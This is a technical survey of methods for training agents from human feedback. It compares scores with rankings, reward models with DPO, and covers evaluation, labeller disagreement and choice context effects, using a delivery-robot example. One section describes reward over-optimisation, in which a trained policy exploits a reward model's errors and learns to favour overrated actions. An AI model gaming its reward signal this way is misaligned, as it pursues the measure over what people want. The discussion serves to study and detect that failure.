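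People repeated their good/bad label 76 per cent of the time but their exact score only 25 per cent. Counting scores within two points of each other as equal raises score agreement to 78 per cent. Random scores would agree 40 per cent of the time under this tolerance, compared with 50 per cent for random good/bad labels, so it isn't unfairly generous. But 27 of the 45 people who gave scores changed their overall pattern significantly between the two halves, compared with 15 of the 45 who gave labels.

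The researchers then trained a separate TAMER agent on each person's feedback. Raw scores worked slightly worse than good/bad labels. When a filter sorted each person's scores into a positive and a negative group and rescaled them, the agents earned 4.2 points more than with labels, on a scale from −50 to 14. The scores contained extra information, but the agents could use it only after the filter corrected for differences in how people scored.

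Turning scores into comparisons is another way to make this correction. Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, used recordings of 50 people scoring agents as the agents played three video games. The same behaviour often received very different scores at different times, so Ji and Chen compared only scores given within about five seconds of each other and treated small differences as ties. They still fitted a reward model to the resulting comparisons.

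For the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, these comparisons produced better agents in all three games than a model fitted directly to the scores they gave. With all 50 people, the comparisons did slightly worse in one game. Letting the 50 individual reward models vote on each comparison fixed this and gave the best overall results. Comparisons therefore corrected for people whose standards drifted over time, but not for people who were inattentive or judged poorly.

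People can also name a better action instead of judging the one the agent took. *Human Feedback as Action Assignment in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Raza and Williams, 2020) compared this with assigning rewards in an online maze game. People were significantly better at teaching the right behaviour when they suggested actions. Assigning rewards took more mental effort, and people became frustrated when the agent kept ignoring them. A suggestion identifies the top-ranked action, but Raza and Williams converted it into a reward based on whether the agent followed it.

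### Language models as judges

Language models now provide much of the feedback that people used to give, and they also compare more accurately than they score. Yu had Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash judge 2,046 written descriptions of simulated spacecraft landings by scoring each from 0 to 10, ranking them in groups, or comparing two at a time. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the models ordered the same way as the task's true return, with a tie counting as half right.

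| Judge | Scores | Rankings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-Lite | 57.1 | 64.3 | 65.2 |
| Flash | 55.3 | 65.7 | 66.0 |

Rankings and comparisons were 7 to 10 points more accurate than scores. The stronger model ranked more accurately than the weaker one but scored less accurately, because it gave nearly half of the descriptions either 0 or 9. Half of the pairs within a group tied when it scored them, compared with fewer than 3 per cent when it ranked them. A finer scale might therefore narrow the gap, although Yu didn't test one.

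None of these accuracies is high, partly because the true return included a detail the instructions left out. The judges' answers often differed from the true return when they compared a craft that had come to rest with one that had run out of time. In 76 per cent of the cases where time ran out, the craft was already standing motionless on both legs, but its engines were still firing slightly, so the simulator withheld the landing bonus. The judges' answers were reasonable given their instructions.

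### What a ranking leaves out

In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue for ratings over comparisons because a comparison supplies at most one bit of information and can't show that both options are bad. They cite an earlier study in which people found rating easier than comparing and did it more successfully.

In R4, people rate trajectories by sorting them into classes such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". The method then draws one trajectory from each class and trains a reward model to put them in the right order. R4 uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't need to assume that the step from "bad" to "neutral" is as large as the step from "neutral" to "good".

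R4 learned faster than all four alternatives in three of six simulated control tasks and reached a higher final return in four of the six. Three of the alternatives learned from comparisons. Each method had the same number of labels, which favoured the comparison methods in one respect, since each comparison covered two trajectories and each rating covered one. But a program produced the ratings from the true returns, so the rating standard never changed. Eight people also rated real recordings, using between four and 12 classes each, and reported a low average workload of about 2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Nobody in that study made comparisons, so it doesn't show whether rating is easier than comparing.

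Action rankings don't show whether the best action on the list is good enough. If every option at the doorway is dangerous, the supervisor can still rank them, and the robot will learn to take the least dangerous one. A developer can fix this with little extra work by asking people to mark the point in each ranking below which actions are unacceptable. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) similarly adds ratings to the comparisons that DPO uses.

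### The same comparisons, with and without a reward model

Whether to fit a reward model is a separate question, best tested by giving methods with and without one the same comparisons. Yu did this in simulated tasks, using a program to produce the comparisons from the true returns. One was the win-rate method described earlier, with and without its critic. The other fitted a reward model and then maximised the predicted reward with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Yu wrote down the main tests and decision rules before running the tests, and trained each method ten times per task. The table gives the average final returns.

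| Task | Win rates | Win rates with critic | Reward model | Comparisons the reward model explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,481 | 2,196 | 2,371 | 99% |
| Hopper | 1,881 | 2,114 | 1,827 | 100% |
| LunarLander | 262 | 258 | 205 | 70% |
| Acrobot | −128 | −86 | −208 | 80% |

Only the difference on LunarLander was statistically significant. The reward model there could not fit 30 per cent of the comparisons using sums of rewards for individual steps, and PPO then maximised this inaccurate reward. Both methods succeeded almost every time on another task, which involved finding a key and opening a door in a small grid. A developer can check what share of the comparisons a reward model fits before training a policy on it. If the share is low, direct training is worth considering.

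Yu also compared the win-rate method with PPO trained on the true numerical rewards, which tests the feedback rather than the reward model. After long training, the win-rate method did significantly better on LunarLander, and the result on Hopper was inconclusive. On HalfCheetah, PPO reached a return of 4,488, about three times that of the win-rate method alone and twice that of the win-rate method with the critic.

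PPO's advantage probably comes from using the reward at every step to train its critic. Losing the size of each reward doesn't seem to explain most of this gap, because a method that kept numerical returns but otherwise worked like win rates reached only 1,622 on HalfCheetah. The reward model didn't close the gap either, even though it ordered 99 per cent of pairs correctly. A model can predict comparisons almost perfectly and still be a much worse training signal than the true reward.

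Khorasani and colleagues report a clearer advantage for direct training in a grid world where 500 simulated annotators voted on pairs of trajectories. Their Dual-Feedback Actor learned faster and obtained more reward than PPO with a reward model, and came close to PPO with the true rewards. Doubling the reward model's training data to 400,000 environment steps didn't change how the three methods ranked.

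This result provides little evidence about noisy human labels, because a panel of 500 is rarely wrong. If each annotator has a 55 per cent chance of choosing the better trajectory, the majority is right about 99 per cent of the time. Each method also had only five training runs. The Dual-Feedback Actor's results on control tasks, described earlier, don't provide evidence about noisy human labels, because those preferences came from numerical rewards.

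### When theory favours each route

For a single decision, DPO and the reward-model approach start from the same objective. They produce the same policy if they have unlimited comparisons that cover every action and networks that can represent the right answer. Theoretical work covers what happens when one of these conditions fails.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, consider limited data. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features, that the logarithm of the policy's probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, and that people follow the Bradley–Terry model. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the policy's shortfall in expected reward after *n* comparisons is

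$$\text{reward model: }\ \beta D+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}},\qquad \text{DPO: }\ \beta D+\frac{d_P}{\beta n},$$

where β is the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy and *D* is the divergence of the best policy from the reference. Both routes pay the first term, so neither does well if the reference policy almost never takes the best action. If β is set to $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, DPO's second term becomes $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, and the comparison depends on whether the reward or the policy is simpler to describe.

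A reward is often simpler than the policy it produces. When a robot learns to swing a ball into a cup, for example, it is easy to check whether the ball landed but hard to specify the movement that gets it there. If the reward has 10 features and the policy has 1,000, DPO needs about 100 times as many comparisons as reward learning to bring its second term down to the same size. Reward learning has less of an advantage with action rankings. When people rank actions by their long-term consequences, the score behind the ranking is an action value, which can be as complicated as the policy. A developer can recover a simple reward from such rankings only by also modelling how actions lead to new states.

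*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) adds that training a reward model first can give a lower error than DPO when few features affect the reward. If only *k* of *d* features matter, a suitable method for fitting the reward model has an error of about $k\log d/n$, while DPO's error is at least proportional to $d/n$. With five relevant features out of 1,000, that is roughly 35/*n* against 1,000/*n*. DPO doesn't get the lower error because its score mixes the reward with the policy's own features, which hides how few features affect the reward.

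The same paper works out which route does better with unlimited data when the networks can't represent the right answer.

| What the networks can represent | Better route |
|---|---|
| The right reward, but not the right policy | Reward model, or a tie |
| The right policy, but not the right reward | DPO, or a tie |
| Neither | Depends on the case |

If a policy can't satisfy every comparison, reinforcement learning favours the compromise with the highest reward, while DPO favours the one that best predicts people's answers, many of which may be about distinctions that hardly matter. If the reward model can't represent the supervisor's preferences, perhaps because the supervisor cares about noise and the model has no feature for it, the policy will learn to maximise the wrong thing. Nika and colleagues find that this leaves a constant error that more comparisons don't remove. DPO's corresponding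 error shrinks if the developer lowers β, though DPO then needs more data.

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) claims that using a reward model works better than DPO when some labels are wrong. In its analysis, a fraction γ of the labels are random. DPO's error is then at least proportional to γ, while the error with a reward model is proportional to γ², provided that at least one of the possible reward models is very close to the truth. For γ = 0.08, γ² is about 0.006.

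If people truly prefer one action 90 per cent of the time but choose at random in 8 per cent of their answers, the observed rate falls to 87 per cent. A reward model fitted to those answers with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss will also learn 87 per cent, even if it could represent the correct reward. Using a reward model therefore helps only if the developer can correct for the random answers, and the same correction could be used in direct training.

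### Coverage and fresh data

A fixed set of comparisons limits DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model in different ways. During reinforcement learning, the policy produces new actions and the reward model scores them. The developer can also apply the penalty for departing from the reference policy to these new actions. Ordinary DPO directly adjusts only the probabilities of actions in its data set, so probability can shift to actions that nobody has ranked.

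The reward model's scores for new actions are still guesses. If no comparison involved driving down the stairs, neither method has any evidence about it. New human comparisons provide that evidence for both methods, and can also make up for the limits of the networks. *Understanding the Performance Gap* shows that DPO and the reward-model method perform identically when the reward and policy networks are equally limited, but that DPO with newly collected comparisons can outperform both. Direct methods therefore lose much of their disadvantage if people are available throughout training. If people can give only one batch of rankings and the agent can easily practise in a simulator, a reward model makes more use of the practice.

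### What a reward model offers and what it risks

A reward model can score behaviour that no person has seen, which lets the agent practise without supervision. A developer can also use it to train a different policy or filter a new data set. DPO's implicit score can do some of this for single decisions, but a policy trained for many steps depends more on its surroundings. If the office building gets a second lift, a reward model should still penalise lost minutes and damage, but the old ranking of actions at the doorway may be wrong. A reward model can also be easier to inspect. A developer can check whether its score falls when the robot dents a trolley, whereas a policy's probabilities combine what people want with how the building works.

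The main risk of using a reward model is *over-optimisation*. The model's score is true quality plus some error, so a policy trained to get high scores also learns to favour actions that the model overrates. Suppose 100 actions are equally good and the model's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring action will, on average, score about 2.5 points above its true quality. With 1,000 actions, the gap grows to about 3.2 points, although the chosen action is no better. When actions do differ in quality, the policy may choose a worse one because the model overrates it.

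Checking a learned model's accuracy on pairs may not reveal that the policy is exploiting the model's errors. In Yu's experiment where a learned model supplied the whole advantage, its accuracy on pairs of states stayed at about 67 per cent throughout the decline. The policy came to exploit the model's errors about actions, which that measure didn't cover.

Direct methods remove the separate reward model and, in their offline form, the search against it, but the error remains. A policy trained on a limited set of rankings also fits a score to them, and long training can push that score far beyond what the data support. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical treatment of both approaches, cites studies of how over-optimisation grows with scale for direct methods as well as for reward models. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing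 the data distribution* (2026) addresses over-optimisation in DPO.

The failure can be harder to notice when the policy is trained directly on rankings. With a reward model, the developer can watch for a score that keeps rising while people's judgements of new behaviour get worse. In direct training, developers usually watch the loss on the ranked pairs, which doesn't measure the quality of unranked actions. In both cases, the developer has to keep collecting human judgements of the policy's current behaviour and stop training when those judgements no longer improve. Strict pairwise voting fits no score, but it can fail too, because its classifiers can be wrong in states that people never judged.

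### Rules for a fair test

The form of the feedback and the use of a reward model are separate choices, so a full test needs four versions of the system.

| Feedback | Without a reward model | With a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | COACH | A model that predicts the scores, then reinforcement learning |
| Rankings | A policy fitted to the rankings | A model fitted to the rankings, then reinforcement learning |

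The two versions that use rankings should share the same rankings, and the two that use scores should share the same scores. A developer may need to collect the scores for COACH separately, though, because its feedback has to describe the current policy.

A comparison of rankings and scores should give each the same amount of supervisor time, rather than the same number of answers. Suppose a supervisor needs 15 seconds to understand a scene, then 25 seconds to rank four actions or 12 seconds to score them. An hour yields 90 rankings or 133 sets of four scores. With 90 of each, the ranking group would work for an hour and the scoring group for about 40 minutes, so the test would favour rankings. The time should include instructions, practice and replays. People in the cup-and-ball study used replays more often when they made comparisons.

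The same kinds of people should give the scores and the rankings, and the developer should assign them to the two groups at random. If each person does both tasks, half should start with scores and half with rankings, because practice and fatigue affect the second task. The judges shouldn't be the method's inventors. Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of preference-based methods published from 2012 to 2024, which found that fewer than half had been tested with people other than the authors. A simulated labeller can't replace human judges here, because it is built on an assumption about how consistent people are.

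Every version should start from the same policy and take the same number of steps in the environment, including steps used to collect data for a reward model and roll-outs used to produce rankings. The learning algorithms should also be tuned equally. Khorasani and colleagues had to rebuild one competing method from its published description and couldn't get it to work well, so its poor result is weak evidence against it. A control like the camera in the cup-and-ball study can show whether one algorithm would have performed better even with perfect feedback.

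The versions should be compared on a measure that none of them trained on, such as new judgements from people who don't know which policy they are watching. The comparison also needs enough training runs to separate a real difference from luck. In an early test by Yu, with three runs per setting, the win-rate method seemed less sensitive to its settings than PPO. With ten runs, that held on LunarLander, but PPO was less sensitive on Acrobot. Yu dropped the claim, following a decision rule written down beforehand.

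## Testing the trained policy and finding what went wrong

A developer usually starts by checking how often the policy agrees with rankings kept out of training. This takes little effort, but, as with the chess programs, it counts every disagreement equally. Suppose a supervisor has ranked four actions in each of 100 scenes, which gives 600 pairs. In 99 scenes, the second-best action takes two minutes longer than the best. The other scene is the top of a staircase, where driving forward wrecks the robot and loses 1,000 minutes of delivery time. Policy 1 matches the supervisor everywhere except at the staircase, where it ranks driving forward first instead of last. Policy 2 matches the supervisor at the staircase but swaps the best two actions in ten other scenes.

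| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with the right top action | 99 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| Pairs in the right order | 597 of 600 | 590 of 600 |
| Total loss | 1,000 minutes | 20 minutes |

Policy 1 does better on both measures of agreement but loses 50 times as much. The test scenes might also not have included the staircase. If one scene in 100 is this dangerous, a random sample of 100 scenes has a 37 per cent chance of containing none of them. Measuring agreement is therefore only the first of several tests, and the later ones require more resources.

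### Agreement with held-out rankings

Top-action agreement is the share of held-out scenes in which the policy's most probable action is the one the person ranked first. If the robot samples its actions from the policy, the average probability the policy gives to the person's first choice is a better measure. Under top-action agreement, a policy that asks 51 per cent of the time and pushes the trolley 49 per cent of the time would count as completely correct when the person ranked asking first.

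After DPO, the developer should check the policy's own probabilities, because the training loss measures only how they have changed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) did this for several well-known language models in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, and found that most gave the preferred answer the higher probability less than 60 per cent of the time on common preference data sets. DPO rarely corrected pairs that the reference policy had ranked wrongly. Early in training, agreement with the preference data rose and fell with the *win rate*, which is how often a judge prefers the model's answers to another model's. Once the policy had moved far from the reference, the two measures moved in opposite directions. Such tests also include pairs of answers the policy would hardly ever produce, a weakness noted in *Preference learning made easy* (2025).

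A single percentage also mixes obvious choices with near ties. Suppose three people rank the actions in each of 100 test scenes, and all three agree on the best action in 70. Two policies could both match the majority in 85 scenes, even if one missed 1 of the 70 clear scenes and 14 of the 30 close ones, while the other missed 10 clear scenes and 5 close ones.

Disagreement in the close scenes may not be a mistake. *GUI-Libra* (2026), a paper on agents that operate computer interfaces, describes a state with two valid actions, only one of which appears in the test data. An agent that takes the recorded action 60 per cent of the time and an invalid one the rest of the time scores 60 per cent. An agent that takes the recorded action 40 per cent of the time and the other valid one the rest of the time scores only 40 per cent, even though all its actions are valid.

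The strength of the policy's preferences is worth checking too. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on human comparisons after reversing some of the labels. Reversing one label in ten lowered accuracy on test pairs by only 0.9 points. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive, halving in the smaller model when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong. If a policy's preferences in clear scenes weaken after the developer adds new rankings, those rankings need checking even if agreement has barely changed.

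### Running the policy

Held-out scenes come from someone else's behaviour, so they can't include problems that only the trained policy causes. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared held-out error with the results of 930 attempts by a real robot arm to put a ball in a basket. The policies imitated human demonstrations instead of learning from rankings, but the held-out test had the same weakness. After training on 200 examples, two of the policies, SmolVLA and π0.5, had almost equal held-out errors, but SmolVLA succeeded in 38 per cent of attempts and π0.5 in 73 per cent.

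Nearly all of that difference came from attempts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm. When the arm moved, the success rates were 71 and 73 per cent. Held-out demonstrations could not reveal this fault, because the demonstrator always moved. Cowling recommends reporting failures to start separately from failures after starting. For the delivery robot, a developer would record completed deliveries, delays, damage, human takeovers and runs in which the robot stopped.

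A robot's mistakes can also lead to more mistakes, because they can take it further from the situations in its training data. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) models this with an error rate that rises after each mistake. If the rate starts at 1 per cent and rises by two percentage points each time, the robot makes about three mistakes in 100 decisions on average. Replaying 100 recorded scenes would predict one, because the replay returns the robot to a familiar state after every mistake.

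When running the policy is expensive, a better offline measure can help a developer decide which versions to try. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) tested 82 driving models in a simulator. Two established measures that count only large errors had correlations of 0.22 and 0.56 with the overall driving score. Giving errors more weight where a model was uncertain raised the correlation to 0.69, and estimating the uncertainty from several models raised it to 0.80. A developer with several rankers could similarly give more weight to mistakes in scenes where the rankers disagree.

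### Looking for the worst cases

Ordinary runs contain few dangerous moments, and the size of an error doesn't show how dangerous it is. *AirPlayground* (2026), a benchmark for flying robots, compared errors that brought the robot closer to an obstacle with errors that took it further away. The average errors were similar, but the collision rate was 37.2 per cent for errors towards the obstacle and 13.1 per cent for errors away from it.

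The developer therefore has to create dangerous situations, preferably in a simulator. The supervisor can list actions that the robot must never take, such as driving down the stairs, and the developer can start runs just before the robot could take them. These runs should vary the lighting, the robot's approach and the obstacles nearby. If the robot makes no fatal mistake in 300 independent runs, its failure rate in situations like these is probably below 1 per cent. If one scene in every 100 contains a staircase, the developer would need about 30,000 scenes of ordinary driving to collect 300 such cases.

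The developer should report the number of unacceptable actions separately. If the developer averages it with delivery times, a few minutes saved in many easy scenes can hide a disastrous action.

### Fresh judgements of the policy's own behaviour

Some faults don't appear in any automatic measure. For example, a robot may deliver on time but keep startling people. To find such faults, the developer runs the finished policy, samples states from those runs and asks people to rank the robot's choice against other actions. The list of actions should be in random order and shouldn't show which one the robot chose. The developer then counts how often the robot's action comes first and compares this with how often one person's first choice matches another's.

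Asking people to explain their answers is a poor test of whether the answers are reliable, and repeating the questions is a better one. Wu had 50 people choose between pairs of AI responses, then sometimes showed them the response they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. They failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps.

### Estimating a new policy's standing from old rankings

Collecting new human judgements takes time, so a developer with 20 versions of a policy may want to know which are worth showing to people. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected with an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do.

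The simplest version uses comparisons of two actions that the old policy, $\pi_0$, sampled independently in the same state. If $a_i^+$ is the preferred action in comparison *i*, the estimated probability that people prefer the new policy's action to the old policy's is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac12\,\frac{\pi(a_i^+\mid s_i)}{\pi_0(a_i^+\mid s_i)}.$$

The estimate for an unchanged policy is 50 per cent. Suppose the old robot chose each of its four actions a quarter of the time, and the new one asks 50 per cent of the time, takes the lift 25 per cent, waits 15 per cent and pushes 10 per cent. Each comparison that asking wins now counts as 1 instead of 0.5. If people always follow the supervisor's ranking, the estimate approaches 66 per cent as the data grow.

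The estimate becomes unstable when the new policy favours actions that the old one rarely took. If an action's probability has risen from 1 to 50 per cent, every comparison it wins counts as 25, so a few answers can decide the result. If the old policy never took the action, the data contain no evidence about it. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that methods of this kind are severely biased when the old policy made no random choices.

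Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) add a model that predicts people's preferences in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*. Their estimate starts from the model's predictions and corrects them using the weighted comparisons. With enough data, it is accurate if either the preference model or the assumed old policy is right, as long as the old policy covers the new one's actions. They tested this on generated film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the labeller. The true preference rate for the new policy was 68.1 per cent. Even when random predictions replaced the preference model's, the estimate became accurate as the data grew. When the assumed old policy was wrong as well, the estimate hardly improved beyond 800 comparisons.

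Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, extend the approach to rankings. They estimate how often the new policy's first action would be the one a person ranks first among the *K* actions shown. If each old ranking covers every available action, as at the doorway, this is the average probability that the new policy gives to people's first choices. Otherwise, the records have to be weighted.

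| Estimator | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | Predicts people's rankings with a fitted Plackett–Luce model | A wrong model gives a wrong estimate |
| Inverse propensity scores (IPS) | Weights each list by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it | A few lists can dominate |
| SetIPS | Does the same for the set of actions shown, ignoring their order | Still unstable if the policies differ greatly |
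| Doubly robust (DR and SetDR) | Corrects the direct method with weighted records | Needs either the model or the old probabilities to be right |

Suppose the old robot listed two of its four equally likely actions, asking and taking the lift, and the person preferred asking. The new policy asks with probability 0.5, takes the lift with probability 0.3 and chooses each of the others with probability 0.1. IPS counts this record as 3.6 if the old robot listed asking first and as 0 if it listed the lift first. Averaging over the two orders gives 1.8 for either one, so the estimate no longer depends on the random order. SetIPS is based on this idea. Bhargava and colleagues calculate the new policy's chance of putting asking first by rescaling 0.5 and 0.3 to add up to one. This is exact when the list contains every action but approximate here, where it gives 1.9 instead of 1.8.

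The estimators were tested on 500 prompts from Nectar, whose rankings came from a language model. The old policy used the language model Phi-3's probabilities, and the new policies moved gradually towards Llama 3's. SetIPS was the most accurate for lists of more than two answers, and IPS was the least accurate throughout. The direct method did well with two answers, but only because most pairs were so close that a constant guess of 50 per cent was nearly right. In separate tests with simulated rankings, SetDR was the most accurate when the preference model was correct.

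The set-based estimators assume that people's rankings don't depend on the order in which the actions appear, so position bias distorts their estimates. All of these methods also keep the recorded states fixed, so they can estimate whether people would prefer the new robot's choice at the old doorway, but not what happens after it takes the lift to a new floor. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Human Feedback* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2023) addresses longer tasks by reconstructing a human reward for each step, which brings back a reward model for testing. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that off-policy evaluation can help select a policy but can't validate behaviour that the data don't support.

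### When people disagree

The tests so far treat the majority view as the right answer, but it may be a view that no single person holds. Suppose three labellers rank the actions at the doorway as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | Lift | Asking | Waiting | Pushing |
| Labeller 2 | Asking | Waiting | Lift | Pushing |
| Labeller 3 | Asking | Lift | Pushing | Waiting |
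| Pooled | Asking | Lift | Waiting | Pushing |

Asking wins eight of its nine comparisons, the lift six, waiting three and pushing one. A pooled Bradley–Terry fit ranks the actions in the same order, shown in the last row of the table. A policy that reproduces this order has 100 per cent agreement with the pooled data but gets one pair wrong for each labeller. The developer should therefore report agreement for each person as well as for the group.

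Pooling also hides how much people care. Suppose one person gains 10 points from asking instead of taking the lift, and another loses 10. Their pooled answers split almost evenly, and would split just as evenly if the second person lost 1,000. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that no algorithm can reliably recover the average reward from pooled comparisons, even with two people, two options and unlimited data. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that DPO has the same limitation.

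Removing inconsistent labellers to reduce disagreement can also change the results. In one analysis in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), it changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. If the labellers who hesitate most are those who see a risk that others miss, removing them would discard the most useful warnings.

### Changing the policy only where nobody loses

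Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization*, use disagreement to limit how far training can change the policy. Their method, SDPO, starts from an existing policy $\pi_0$ and looks for a new one that is at least as good for every person, whatever rewards lie behind that person's ranking. If $a_{(i)}$ is the action a person ranks in place *i*, this means that

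$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi(a_{(i)}\mid s)\ge\sum_{i=1}^{k}\pi_0(a_{(i)}\mid s)\quad\text{for every }k.$$

The new policy must be at least as likely as the old one to choose each person's favourite action, one of their top two, one of their top three, and so on. Moving probability from one action to another that everyone ranks higher always satisfies this condition.

Suppose the robot starts with a probability of one quarter for each action. All three labellers in the table rank asking above waiting and pushing, and the lift above pushing, so SDPO can move probability from waiting and pushing to asking, and from pushing to the lift. It can't move any from the lift to asking, because labeller 1 prefers the lift. So the robot will keep taking the lift at least a quarter of the time, even though the other two labellers would rather it asked.

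SDPO samples several outputs and goes through the people who rank them in random order. It gives each person's favourite the probability of the outputs that everyone ranks below it. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy towards these target probabilities, without fitting a reward model.

The experiment used a simulated robot that moves across a flat area to a goal. Two programs ranked whole trajectories, so the experiment did not test rankings of single actions. Both programs ranked short routes higher, but only one ranked routes lower for entering certain grey regions. The table gives the average change in reward from the starting policy, in standard deviations of that policy's reward.

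| Method | Ranker 1 | Ranker 2 | Both rewards combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined true rewards | +0.84 | −0.40 | +0.55 |
| Self-play preference optimization | +1.80 | −0.22 | +1.77 |
| SDPO | +0.62 | +0.44 | +1.09 |

Only SDPO improved results for both rankers. Self-play preference optimization, which trains directly on comparisons of the policy's own trajectories, produced a much larger combined gain but made results worse for the second ranker. After training on the combined true rewards, the robot took only one type of route, while with SDPO it still took a range of routes.

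Protecting everyone reduces the combined gain. The reduction can be larger with more people, since one person with an opposite ranking can block almost every change, even when the starting policy is bad. SDPO also needs everyone to rank the same options, and it protects only the people who gave rankings.

### When the list changes the preference

Disagreement can also come from the list of actions. Because Plackett–Luce uses only the differences between scores, adding a third action can't change the odds between the other two, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

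Suppose people are evenly split between asking and the lift, and the developer adds a second, equally polite wording of the request. Plackett–Luce predicts one third for each option, so the lift would lose a third of its supporters. But people who wanted the lift have little reason to switch, so it will probably keep half the choices and each wording will get a quarter. Comparing the lift with the original wording would then suggest a two-to-one preference for the lift, although nobody's opinion has changed.

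This is the *similarity effect*. *Learning Context-Dependent Choice Functions* (2019) describes two others. In the *attraction effect*, an option gains support when the list includes a similar but clearly worse one. A slow lift at the far end of the building might make the nearby lift look better than asking. In the *compromise effect*, an option gains support when a more extreme alternative makes it the middle choice. In *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019) tested independence on two collections of real choices and strongly rejected it in both.

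Models that act as labellers have the same problem. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) asked a commercial model, Jev, to choose between labels for short texts. When they added a paraphrase of the wrong label, the average probability of the right label fell only from 0.66 to 0.64, while the Plackett–Luce rule predicted 0.49. Every type of added option shifted the odds between the original two labels, and longer lists shifted them further. Asking a separate yes-or-no question about each option removed the effect but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points.

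These shifts change what the policy learns. Procaccia and colleagues had a language model judge descriptions of Paris while playing three types of annotator. Adding near-copies of some descriptions changed the topic with the highest learned reward from romance to art. Giving similar descriptions less weight kept the results stable, but doing so requires a good measure of similarity.

A developer can check for such effects by showing people some scenes with and without one extra action and counting how often the order of the other actions changes. If it changes often, the developer should merge near-duplicate actions and use the same lists of actions when comparing policies.

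### Tracing a symptom to its cause

The same behaviour can have several causes. A robot may always wait because the rankings favoured the first item on the list, because it was trained too much on a few scenes, or because the supervisors really do prefer waiting. The developer can tell these causes apart by changing one thing at a time.

Position bias needs a direct test because people don't notice it in themselves. Wu describes an experiment in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. A model that acts as a labeller needs more than one test. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) found that one model's preferred position reversed between judging humour and judging helpfulness.

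| Symptom | Likely causes | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted choices: the robot takes actions that help at once but cause trouble later | People ranked immediate results, or imagined a continuation that the robot can't carry out | Show people how the robot usually continues, then have them rank the same actions again; compare their answers with roll-outs |
| Drift to unranked actions: the training loss falls while the robot does things nobody has judged | The loss fixes only the differences between ranked actions, or the lists omitted important actions | Track the total probability of the ranked actions during training; have people rank the robot's new favourites |
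| Position bias: an action does better in one place on the list | Labellers favour that place, or the robot's own choice always appeared there | Repeat questions with the order reversed, separately for each kind of question and labeller |
| Collapse onto one action: the robot does the same thing where people's choices vary | Training continued too long, the penalty for leaving the reference policy was too weak, or pooling hid a minority | Compare the robot's choices with each person's first choices, state by state; test earlier versions of the policy |
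| Errors that build up: single choices look good, but long runs fail | Early mistakes lead to states that no ranking covers | Plot agreement with fresh rankings against time since the start; restart failed runs from a good state halfway through |
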